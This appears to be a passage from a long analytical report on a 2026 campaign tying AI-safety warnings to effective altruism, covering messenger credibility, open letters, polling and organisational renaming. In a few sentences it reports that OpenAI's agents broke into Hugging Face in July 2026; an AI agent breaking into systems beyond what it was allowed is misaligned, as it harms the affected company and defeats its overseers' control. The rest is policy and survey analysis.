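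It placed Amodei at the foundation of the movement. That is an exaggeration, since Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have a far better claim to having founded it, though AFP also describes Amodei as a key figure in its early days. The adviser called Amodei's family and professional links "The Anthropic knot", referring among others to his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. These links are real, and Scribner cites *Time* magazine's finding that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. But the adviser did not directly attribute the views on abortion, animals or digital minds to Amodei, leaving readers to make that connection themselves.

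Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. That helps explain why they singled him out when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development. The same attacks would have been harder to make against Musk, who has no comparable reputation as an effective altruist and had called Anthropic's AI a threat to Western civilisation before changing his mind about the company.

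### How the attacks worked

The campaign linked warnings about AI to effective altruism, and effective altruism to views that most Americans would find odd or offensive. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* is the most extreme example. It starts with Singer's views on newborn infants, moves to an article in which MacAskill and the philosopher Amanda Askell discussed killing predators to reduce animal suffering, and notes that Askell now works at Anthropic. This shifts the reader's attention from whether AI is dangerous to infanticide and killing predators.

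The attacks also contained several different charges, and some of these would be much better reasons than others to doubt a warning about AI.

| Charge | What it implies about the speakers | What it would mean for the warning, if true |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is a "hoax" (Trump) | They do not believe what they say | Their word is worth very little |
| The movement is a "cult" (New York Post) | They believe it, but judge badly | They might give the same warning whatever the evidence |
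| There is a "doom pipeline" (the memo) | They share funders and training | Many warnings should count as only a few |
| They put shrimp over families (the memo) | Their priorities are unusual | Their policies may ask too much, but the danger could still be real |
| Slowing down helps China (the administration) | They underestimate a rival | Slowing down may cost more than they admit |

The first two charges are hard to make against the same person, because someone who invents a danger is dishonest, while a member of a doomsday cult usually believes the danger is real. The movement could contain both cynical leaders and sincere followers, but the first charge fits Coxon poorly, since he left without his shares, and Hubinger had little to gain by saying that his employer lacked a plan.

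The pipeline charge is the most relevant to whether warnings about AI should be believed. Listeners have good reason to ask whether the people giving those warnings reached their views independently, as the earlier dispute over congressional fellows showed. But the charge is not grounds for dismissing every warning. Altman and Musk run companies that compete with Anthropic, and no shared funder explains why they agreed with Amodei.

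The shrimp charge is probably the most memorable, but it is much weaker evidence. Like The Economist's complaint about insect welfare, it is about the movement's priorities more than its members' reports of what AI systems do. If people who accept one strange conclusion accept others too easily, that is mainly a reason to be cautious about their long chains of reasoning.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software and defence company Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in a post that ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) quotes in Spanish. He wrote that the old vanguard claimed special knowledge of history's inevitable course, and that the new one claims special knowledge of humanity's probable course. Both, he argued, conclude that a small enlightened group must restrain everyone else for their own good. This is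 a serious objection to letting a few experts decide AI policy by themselves, but it does not address whether the experts' probability estimates are right. Claiming special knowledge of what is likely is also not suspect in itself, since weather forecasters do the same.

Most people who saw the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" probably knew nothing about effective altruism, because only 1–2% of American adults could show any knowledge of it in early 2025. This gave the administration a chance to define the movement for them. The slogan also supplied a party cue, which in the experiments on leaders' positions often moved opinion more than arguments did. It is almost purely a cue, since supporters can tell from it which side they are on without considering anything about AI.

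### Critics who still took the risk seriously

The Economist's leader makes a comparison with Lenin very similar to Sankar's. Lenin thought that intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood workers' interests better than the workers did, and the newspaper worries that effective altruists could likewise come to disregard other people's rights and opinions. It is alarmed that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI.

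However, it grants that effective altruists "have a point" about AI's risks to humanity, and notes that many recent incidents resemble frightening scenarios they described on blogs years earlier. It also cites OpenAI's decision on 28 September to scrap the release of a model that had appeared too dangerous in testing. These observations are about AI systems, so a low opinion of the movement's philosophy does not undermine them.

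The writer at Talking Points Memo reached a similar position from the left, finding the movement's ideas absurd but not concluding that AI was therefore safe. Neither publication had much sympathy for effective altruism that might have biased it towards the warning, and neither was under the pressure Republicans now faced to agree with their president.

Other critics rejected both the group and its claims. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that its claims about AI safety were false.

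The memo portrayed effective altruists as caring too much about distant strangers and shrimp, but a critic on the left accused them of almost the opposite loyalties. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that the movement helps billionaires keep their wealth, and that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Answering the conservative complaint by stressing how many successful technology founders support the movement would make the left-wing complaint worse.

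### Distance from Anthropic, explanations from the movement

Anthropic's leaders had been distancing themselves from effective altruism well before the memo. In 2025, Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term, and Askell said it was not a theme of the organisation. The memo mentioned Dario Amodei despite his denials.

The movement's organisations chose to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in November that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely, and that it could better explain its approach to difficult trade-offs. This reading is too generous to the memo, whose author had looked for the views that would most repel conservatives. A clearer explanation of shrimp welfare would probably have given the author more material to use against the movement.

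Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, saw an advantage in having no leader or spokesperson, even if the movement's story sometimes goes untold as a result. He did not mention the drawback that opponents can choose any member with an embarrassing blog post to represent everyone, and nobody has the authority to say that the post does not reflect the movement's views.

Singer replied more combatively in his column. He wrote that he had at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire, and asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. On 20 October his newsletter published *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), which cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

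That figure is evidence against the charge that effective altruists do not care about living people. It may improve the movement's reputation for good intentions, but it is little evidence of whether its members can forecast AI. To persuade people of its claims about AI, the movement would need to discuss the forecasts and incidents themselves. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the movement's New York conference, came closer to this when he told AFP that he had at first found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" and later decided he was "totally wrong". This is weak evidence, since it is only one attendee's change of mind.

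By November, some conservative criticism had moved beyond AI. On 8 November, Hot Air's *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) introduced effective altruism as a "new fad" and blamed well-meaning donors and governments for wasted climate spending, malaria deaths after bans on the pesticide DDT, and forced abortions during campaigns against population growth. Those campaigns took place decades before effective altruism existed, and malaria prevention, as Scribner notes, was one of the causes with which the movement first grew. Readers who knew the movement only from the Pentagon's posts could not easily have known either fact.

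### Officials who kept discussing the risk

Curi and Caputo report that the memo's author had Trump in mind as a reader. Trump had already called the danger a hoax. In May he had also sided with Sacks by dropping a planned executive order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review. The campaign therefore did not cause his opposition to strict rules, though it may have made it more embarrassing for him to change his mind later.

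Several of Trump's senior officials took the danger seriously throughout. The Hindustan Times article on the White House dispute reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were unhappy that the order had been dropped. Bessent feared that cyberattacks using AI could disrupt the banking system. They persuaded Trump to sign a shorter version, then met other officials almost daily for months to discuss risks and possible safeguards. White House officials also held regular calls with AI executives, including some from Anthropic.

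Bessent's worry about banks does not depend on any view of human extinction, and he could discuss it without mentioning effective altruism. An official in that position can adopt part of the AI-safety community's agenda while avoiding the community. This may frustrate campaigners, but who gets the credit makes little difference to the policy.

Their opponents also had influence that did not depend on the label. Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Trump their concerns about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the plan stalled. Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for slower development only days before, so people who support a warning may still oppose a particular institution.

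The evidence that reputation mattered is clearer for access to the president. Months before the memo, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. They also describe a view in the White House that Anthropic employed too many Democrats and "strange Californians". So an unwelcome messenger can lose a meeting while his company keeps talking to other officials. Effective altruism was only one of several reasons Amodei was unwelcome, so it is unclear from this episode how much the label contributed.

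### What the polls can show

The campaign did not cause an obvious collapse in public concern about AI. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters saw AI as a risk to humankind's future, about the same as in August 2025. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans believed that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The two polls asked different groups different questions, so comparing them cannot show a trend.

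Forlini also suggests that feeling against AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. The Politico figure cannot show this by itself because it measures opinion at only one point in time. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison is better evidence because it uses two dates, but they are 14 months apart, and the attacks took up only the last few weeks of that period.

In the same months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Coxon resigned in September, and the heads of several AI companies then asked for slower development. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council in the week of the memo that no state or company could manage the risks alone. Even two polls, one taken just before the Pentagon's post and the other two weeks later, would have measured the combined effect of these warnings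 and the attacks.

Concern could therefore have held steady or risen even if the attacks worked. Suppose the incidents and warnings alone would have raised concern by 8 percentage points, and the attacks removed a quarter of that effect, roughly what partisan attacks on ChatGPT did in the experiment described earlier. Concern would still have risen by 6 points. A journalist might report that the campaign had backfired, even though concern would have risen by 2 points more without it.

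If concern had fallen in October, the attacks might not have been the cause, since people might have lost interest after the first shock of the Hugging Face incident. The attacks could also have increased concern by publicizing the warnings.

An overall figure can also hide a growing division between the parties. The next table uses invented numbers for an electorate split equally between Democrats and Republicans.

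| | Democrats concerned | Republicans concerned | All voters | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 66% | 58% | 62% | 8 points |
| After the attacks | 72% | 52% | 62% | 20 points |

Here the overall result has not changed, but the subject has become much more partisan. The steady Reuters/Ipsos total doesn't show whether anything like this happened in autumn 2026. Ordinary polls could also miss a real 5-point widening of the party gap, even though it might matter a good deal in Congress. If each of two polls interviewed 1,000 voters, half from each party, chance alone could easily move the overall figure by 4 points and the party gap by 8 or 9.

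A wider gap between the parties would not prove that Republicans had followed Trump either. Democrats might have become more worried because Trump called the danger a hoax. The two parties' supporters may also have seen different coverage of the same incidents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need answers from each party's supporters to identical questions asked shortly before and shortly after 14 September. Ideally they would also know which respondents had heard the attacks, though people who follow political news closely differ from others in many ways.

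Singer's newsletter, citing The Economist, reports that effective altruism has majority support among people familiar with it, and contrasts this with Trump's net approval rating of −26. The comparison favors the movement because almost everyone knows who Trump is, whereas effective altruism is fairly obscure and many of the people who know of it probably sought it out.

Support among people who are familiar with the movement is also a poor way to track the campaign's effect, because the campaign changes who is familiar. Suppose that 2% of adults knew of effective altruism beforehand and 68% of them liked it. The attacks then introduce it to another 8%, of whom 30% like it. Support among everyone who knows of it becomes

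(2 × 68% + 8 × 30%) / 10 = 37.6%

Support would have fallen by about 30 points even though nobody had changed their mind, and the movement would have more admirers than before. Pollsters could avoid this problem by surveying a sample of all adults and separately reporting the share who have never heard of the movement.

In early 2025, before the campaign, Rethink Priorities measured reactions to effective altruism by party, and Walter and colleagues measured liberals' and conservatives' trust in AI scientists. Researchers could repeat both surveys with the same wording to see whether the gaps have widened. To separate the effect of the attacks from that of everything else since 2025, they would need a randomised experiment like the one outlined earlier, with the Pentagon's post as the hostile description of the movement.

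## Open letters, unexpected allies and changes of name

People who fear that a bad reputation is driving away AI safety's audience have asked others to deliver the warning and have changed the names of their organisations and ideas. Both practices began before the attacks of autumn 2026, which made them more tempting.

### Three letters

An open letter lets an organisation present its message under better-known names than its own. The Center for AI Safety did this in 2023 with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of three AI companies, Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and several Chinese scientists. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award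 with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign.

The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when people know it and know that others know it too. A list of names can help someone like the editor at The American Conservative, who accepted a warning but was embarrassed to say so.

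The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, recruited a politically wider group of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 they called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds that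 Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, was one of Trump's earliest supporters. More than 50,000 people eventually signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The institute also published a poll in which, according to Transformer, 30% of American adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. Only 5% favoured unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used this last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because a person can want some regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

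On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They saw a real risk that AI would soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the appeal. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

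| | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Prepare tools for slowing AI development |
| Addressed to | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| Main signatories | AI scientists and company heads | Scientists, clergy, celebrities and political figures from left and right | Employees of AI companies |
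| Purpose | Show that experts take the risk seriously | Show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence | Gain the option of slowing down later |

The wording of the 2026 open letter helped determine who would sign it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised it for distinguishing preparing for a slowdown from actually slowing down, and for not spelling out the threat to human survival. These choices let people sign without sharing his view of the danger. Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. He compared it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and announce that it "could help create dramatically better commutes".

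Both are right about what they describe, but the signatories' own comments show the drawback of broad wording. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, though he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines hoped that the companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. More than a thousand signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence of how likely those insiders think a catastrophe is.

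Politicians have reacted unevenly. The 2025 letter appeared a week after David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and the White House continued the attack even though Bannon and Moore had signed the letter. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on companies to work together to "pace the frontier". The sponsors had adopted the employees' phrase, but they were already among the most committed supporters of AI regulation.

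### Speakers who contradict their own side

The case for recruiting Bannon or an OpenAI scientist rests on research about *unexpected messengers*, sources that take a position against their apparent interest or their group's usual view. In an influential experiment published in 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Students who believed the candidate had a business background, or was addressing the company's supporters, found him less biased and more persuasive than did those who believed he was an environmentalist addressing environmentalists.

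Listeners seem to ask why a speaker is taking a position. If the speaker's background or audience explains the position, listeners have less reason to think the facts do. The experiment separated the suspicion that speakers know only one side of a question from the suspicion that they know better but say what suits them. Critics tend to direct the first at effective altruists, whom they see as trapped in one way of thinking, and the second at the heads of AI companies.

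Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested unexpected messengers on a real controversy, the false rumour that Barack Obama's health-care law required old people to discuss euthanasia with officials. In May 2010, two months after Congress passed the law, he divided 1,701 Americans into five groups. One group read nothing, and another read a news story containing only the rumour. The other three read the rumour and a correction from medical and retirees' associations. Two of these also read a politician's denial, one from a Republican and the other from a Democrat.

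The first three columns of figures show the percentage who rejected the rumour. The last shows support for the law among attentive readers, the roughly 55% who passed two checks that they were following the survey's instructions.

| What people read | Everyone | Attentive readers | Attentive readers who returned a week later | Support for the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 57% | 51% |
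| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 42% |
| Plus non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| Plus that correction and a Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% | 48% |
| Plus that correction and a Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% | 37% |

Among attentive readers, the Republican's denial added nine points to the non-partisan correction, while the Democrat's added nothing. The nine-point gain was just short of statistical significance, and in the full sample the three corrections did about equally well. A week later, the attentive readers had become less certain again, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

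Among attentive readers, the Republican's denial seemed to work best on both Democrats and Republicans, though the groups were small. If people had simply followed their own party, Democrats should have responded more to the Democrat. However, the Republican, Senator John Isakson, was an imperfect example of someone speaking against his interests, because he had helped to draft the provision that the rumour distorted.

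Benegal and Scruggs found a similar pattern on climate change. According to Michigan Public's *Study* (2018), participants read articles with false information about the climate, and some then read a correction attributed to a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist. Corrections attributed to a Republican were the most persuasive. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports that this held whatever the reader's party, although the size of the effect varied by party.

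Benegal and Scruggs explain this advantage by saying that speaking up about climate change is rare for Republicans and may hurt them. *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) gives the example of Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. If they are right, the advantage should shrink as more Republicans speak up, because each new one will be less surprising. Inglis's defeat also shows why such speakers are hard to recruit.

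A later experiment was less encouraging. Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*, tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. Citing a scientific consensus never made a correction more effective. According to PoliSciData's *Consensus Beats Partisanship?*, an endorsement from the reader's own party did not help either, and one from the other party made the correction less credible. This does not directly contradict Benegal and Scruggs, since endorsing a consensus is different from a politician making the correction, but it suggests that support from a politician the reader favors does not reliably make a correction more effective.

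It also raises a doubt about politically mixed letters. A conservative might find the superintelligence statement more acceptable because Bannon signed it, but less acceptable because Susan Rice did too. Readers of a news story may also notice only the most famous signatory, probably Prince Harry in this case. Nobody appears to have tested a mixed list against a single-party one, so its advantage over a well-chosen individual is a matter of judgement.

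### Whether AI insiders speak against their interests

An AI executive who warns of catastrophe looks like an unexpected messenger, as an oil executive who warned about climate change would. Critics say the warning may instead serve the company's interests. Calling a technology dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors. Or the company may be seeking regulatory capture, as Sacks said of Anthropic.

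The first explanation is harder to apply to "Pacing the Frontier" than to the 2023 statement. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A claim that AI may soon automate its own development could raise those expectations, but a serious prospect of slower development should lower them, and employees who own shares in their company would lose money too.

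But a slowdown that binds everyone may suit a company that would lose out by slowing down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 4 if it races while the other slows, 3 if both slow, 2 if both race and 1 if it slows alone. Whatever the other company does, racing is worth one point more (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get from a rule that made both slow down.

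Asking for such a rule is not a sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a unilateral pause would be. It is not evidence of insincerity either, since an honest company that feared a catastrophe would also ask for one. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, outside experts explain that the companies want neutral rules because a company that slows down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

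Most of the employees were also signing a letter that their employers supported. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Some signatories may still have expected trouble. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity protects them, but it also prevents readers from checking who they are or what they stand to gain.

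Anthropic's presence both strengthens and weakens the letter. Mowshowitz reports an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI company DeepMind, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their staff, based on rough employee numbers from LinkedIn. A critic who regards Anthropic as a branch of effective altruism could discount half of these names. That would leave 549 from the other companies, though some of those people may also have ties to the movement.

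Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had spoken more clearly against their employers' interests. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its AI, they signed a letter urging limits on such uses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that their employers were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories were therefore asking their employers to turn down business out of solidarity with a competitor. That makes the hype explanation implausible, though the letter is evidence about military AI, not extinction.

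On other questions, safety and profit favor the same policy. In July 2026, Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It instead published its own position, in which Amodei asked for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison, 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, often to make a cheap competitor. Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His reasons may be sincere, but a company that cared only about revenue would also want to stop rivals from copying its models.

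"AI insider" is too broad a category to count for or against a warning. Jacob Coxon's warning should carry more weight than an executive's call for a rule that would bind competitors, because Coxon had less to gain from a false alarm. The public may not draw such distinctions. Warnings attributed to Musk, Altman and Amodei did not persuade conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, and nobody has tested whether they would respond better to an employee who had given something up.

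### What people think of the names

Changing a name is easier than winning a senator's support. Before the 2026 attacks, Rethink Priorities ran three pilot surveys on names and descriptions, funded first by donors on Manifund and then by Open Philanthropy. Respondents rated how much they liked each name or description on a seven-point scale.

In the first survey, about 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each with a moderate and a more controversial description. For AI, the moderate description mentioned research and regulation to make advanced AI safe, and the controversial one mentioned threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was hardly any difference for pandemics or climate change. Democrats liked the causes more than Republicans did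 under either description, so a more moderate description would not remove the partisan gap.

The second survey tested whether people were reacting to the terms or to the ideas behind them. About 2,100 American adults were randomly assigned to rate terms such as "effective altruism" alone, descriptions without the terms, or both together. Most terms did worse alone than with a description, apparently because people stayed neutral about phrases they did not understand. "Longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, did badly in all three groups. The idea is therefore unpopular as well as the word, and a new name would not fix that.

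In the third, about 1,200 British adults rated specific causes and broader movements, each presented with a name and description. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving. The gap between AI safety and effective giving was modest. A randomly chosen person had about a 61% chance of rating AI safety higher, where 50% would mean no difference.

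These results give some support to presenting AI safety under its own name. They also show that people are bad at guessing which names will work. Before Rethink Priorities released the results, users of the forecasting site Manifold bet on six of the comparisons and got four wrong. For example, they wrongly expected British people to prefer "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction".

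However, the surveys mostly measured first impressions. Few respondents can have known much about effective altruism, and each rated several items side by side, which tends to exaggerate differences that people wouldn't otherwise notice. A name that strangers like may still put off a congressional aide who remembers FTX. People who like a name also may not believe a forecast or join an organisation.

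### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it changed its name mainly because it was working more with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. That is a sensible reason, and it does not depend on any wish to escape the movement's reputation. But a name without unwelcome political associations would also help a funder attract new donors, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much reputation mattered.

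Coefficient Giving's new name has not separated it from effective altruism, even for friendly writers. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a long-standing member of the movement, counts the funder's early support for campaigns to build more housing among effective altruism's achievements. She wants the public to know about such work, but her defence of the movement depends on the same connection that a critic would use to attack the funder.

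Critics can also coin their own name for these communities. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, groups effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism, AI-safety research and parts of the AI industry together as the "EA formation". He considers arguments about who is a member pointless because he is concerned with a shared way of thinking. He has friends in the formation and thinks its aims mostly good, but he argues that its members readily put a probability on an outcome and seldom doubt the framework that produced the number. An organisation cannot answer this objection by changing its name, because the objection concerns how its staff reason.

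Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism without adopting a new name, but their denials have had little visible effect. AFP's article in Khaleej Times mentions Dario Amodei's distance from the movement in half a sentence, then turns to his family's ties to it. A person can truthfully say that they do not identify with a movement while having relatives, colleagues and early investors who do, but the denial may still sound like concealment to someone who learns of those ties afterwards.

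OpenAI's claim in 2023 that none of its directors were effective altruists shows how this can go wrong. The claim may have been defensible on a narrow definition of membership, but that didn't help once news coverage focused on the directors' ties to the movement.

### Separate, disclosed or defended

The best argument for separate names is that the ideas are separate. Olvera writes that AI safety now trains its own recruits, many of whom join because of AI rather than effective altruism, and that many people who work on computer chips or cybersecurity would rather not be called "AI safety". She also says that people who put the chance of extinction above 50% are a loud minority. Disagreeing with that estimate, or with effective altruists' views on shrimp, is no good reason to reject a test of whether a model can hack a bank. Separate names can also protect partners, such as the organisations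 that refused to be publicly associated with EA Netherlands.

The argument fails where a new name hides a tie that matters. A senator who hears the same advice from a think tank, a fellow and a campaign group should know if one foundation pays all three. Keeping quiet may also backfire. Suppose that a speaker loses 2 points of support by mentioning a tie at the start, and 10 if a journalist reveals it later. Silence is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. The chance might be that low for a small local group, but it is almost certainly higher for a well-funded organisation in Washington, after Politico and others spent years tracing grants and past jobs.

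No experiment appears to have measured those two harms for effective altruism or AI safety. The closest evidence is Zhang's study of *Nature*, which found that the journal's endorsement of Biden reduced trust in it most among Trump supporters who had not expected the endorsement. This suggests a surprise does more damage than a known affiliation, though the endorsement was a public act and not a hidden tie. However, the sleeper-effect research suggests that early disclosure could stop some listeners from ever taking in the arguments.

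Disclosure can take a single sentence, as it did when Transformer covered the superintelligence statement and noted that the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher. An organisation could also state who funds it under its own name, without calling itself part of effective altruism, and let readers decide how much that matters. This would not satisfy everyone. Fortune called the influence of Horizon's funder covert, but Horizon could at least answer by pointing to the fellows named on its website.

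The remaining option is to defend effective altruism openly, as Zachary Robinson and Olvera do. This can correct plain errors, such as the belief that the movement works only on AI. But it keeps the name in the news, and if the defender also warns about AI, it strengthens the association between the movement and those warnings. Berinsky offers some reassurance about the publicity. In a second experiment, with 1,000 people in October 2010, repeating an accusation in order to answer it did not backfire. A story that repeated the rumour and then had Isakson deny it did at least as well as one that gave only the correct information.

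His first experiment suggests that a group's own members may not be the best people to do the answering. Among attentive readers, 37% supported the Democrats' law when a Democrat defended it, compared with 48% when a Republican did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Effective altruists who explain effective altruism are in the Democrat's position. A harsh critic of the movement that still took the AI warnings seriously, such as The Economist, may have given those warnings more credibility than any of the movement's members could.
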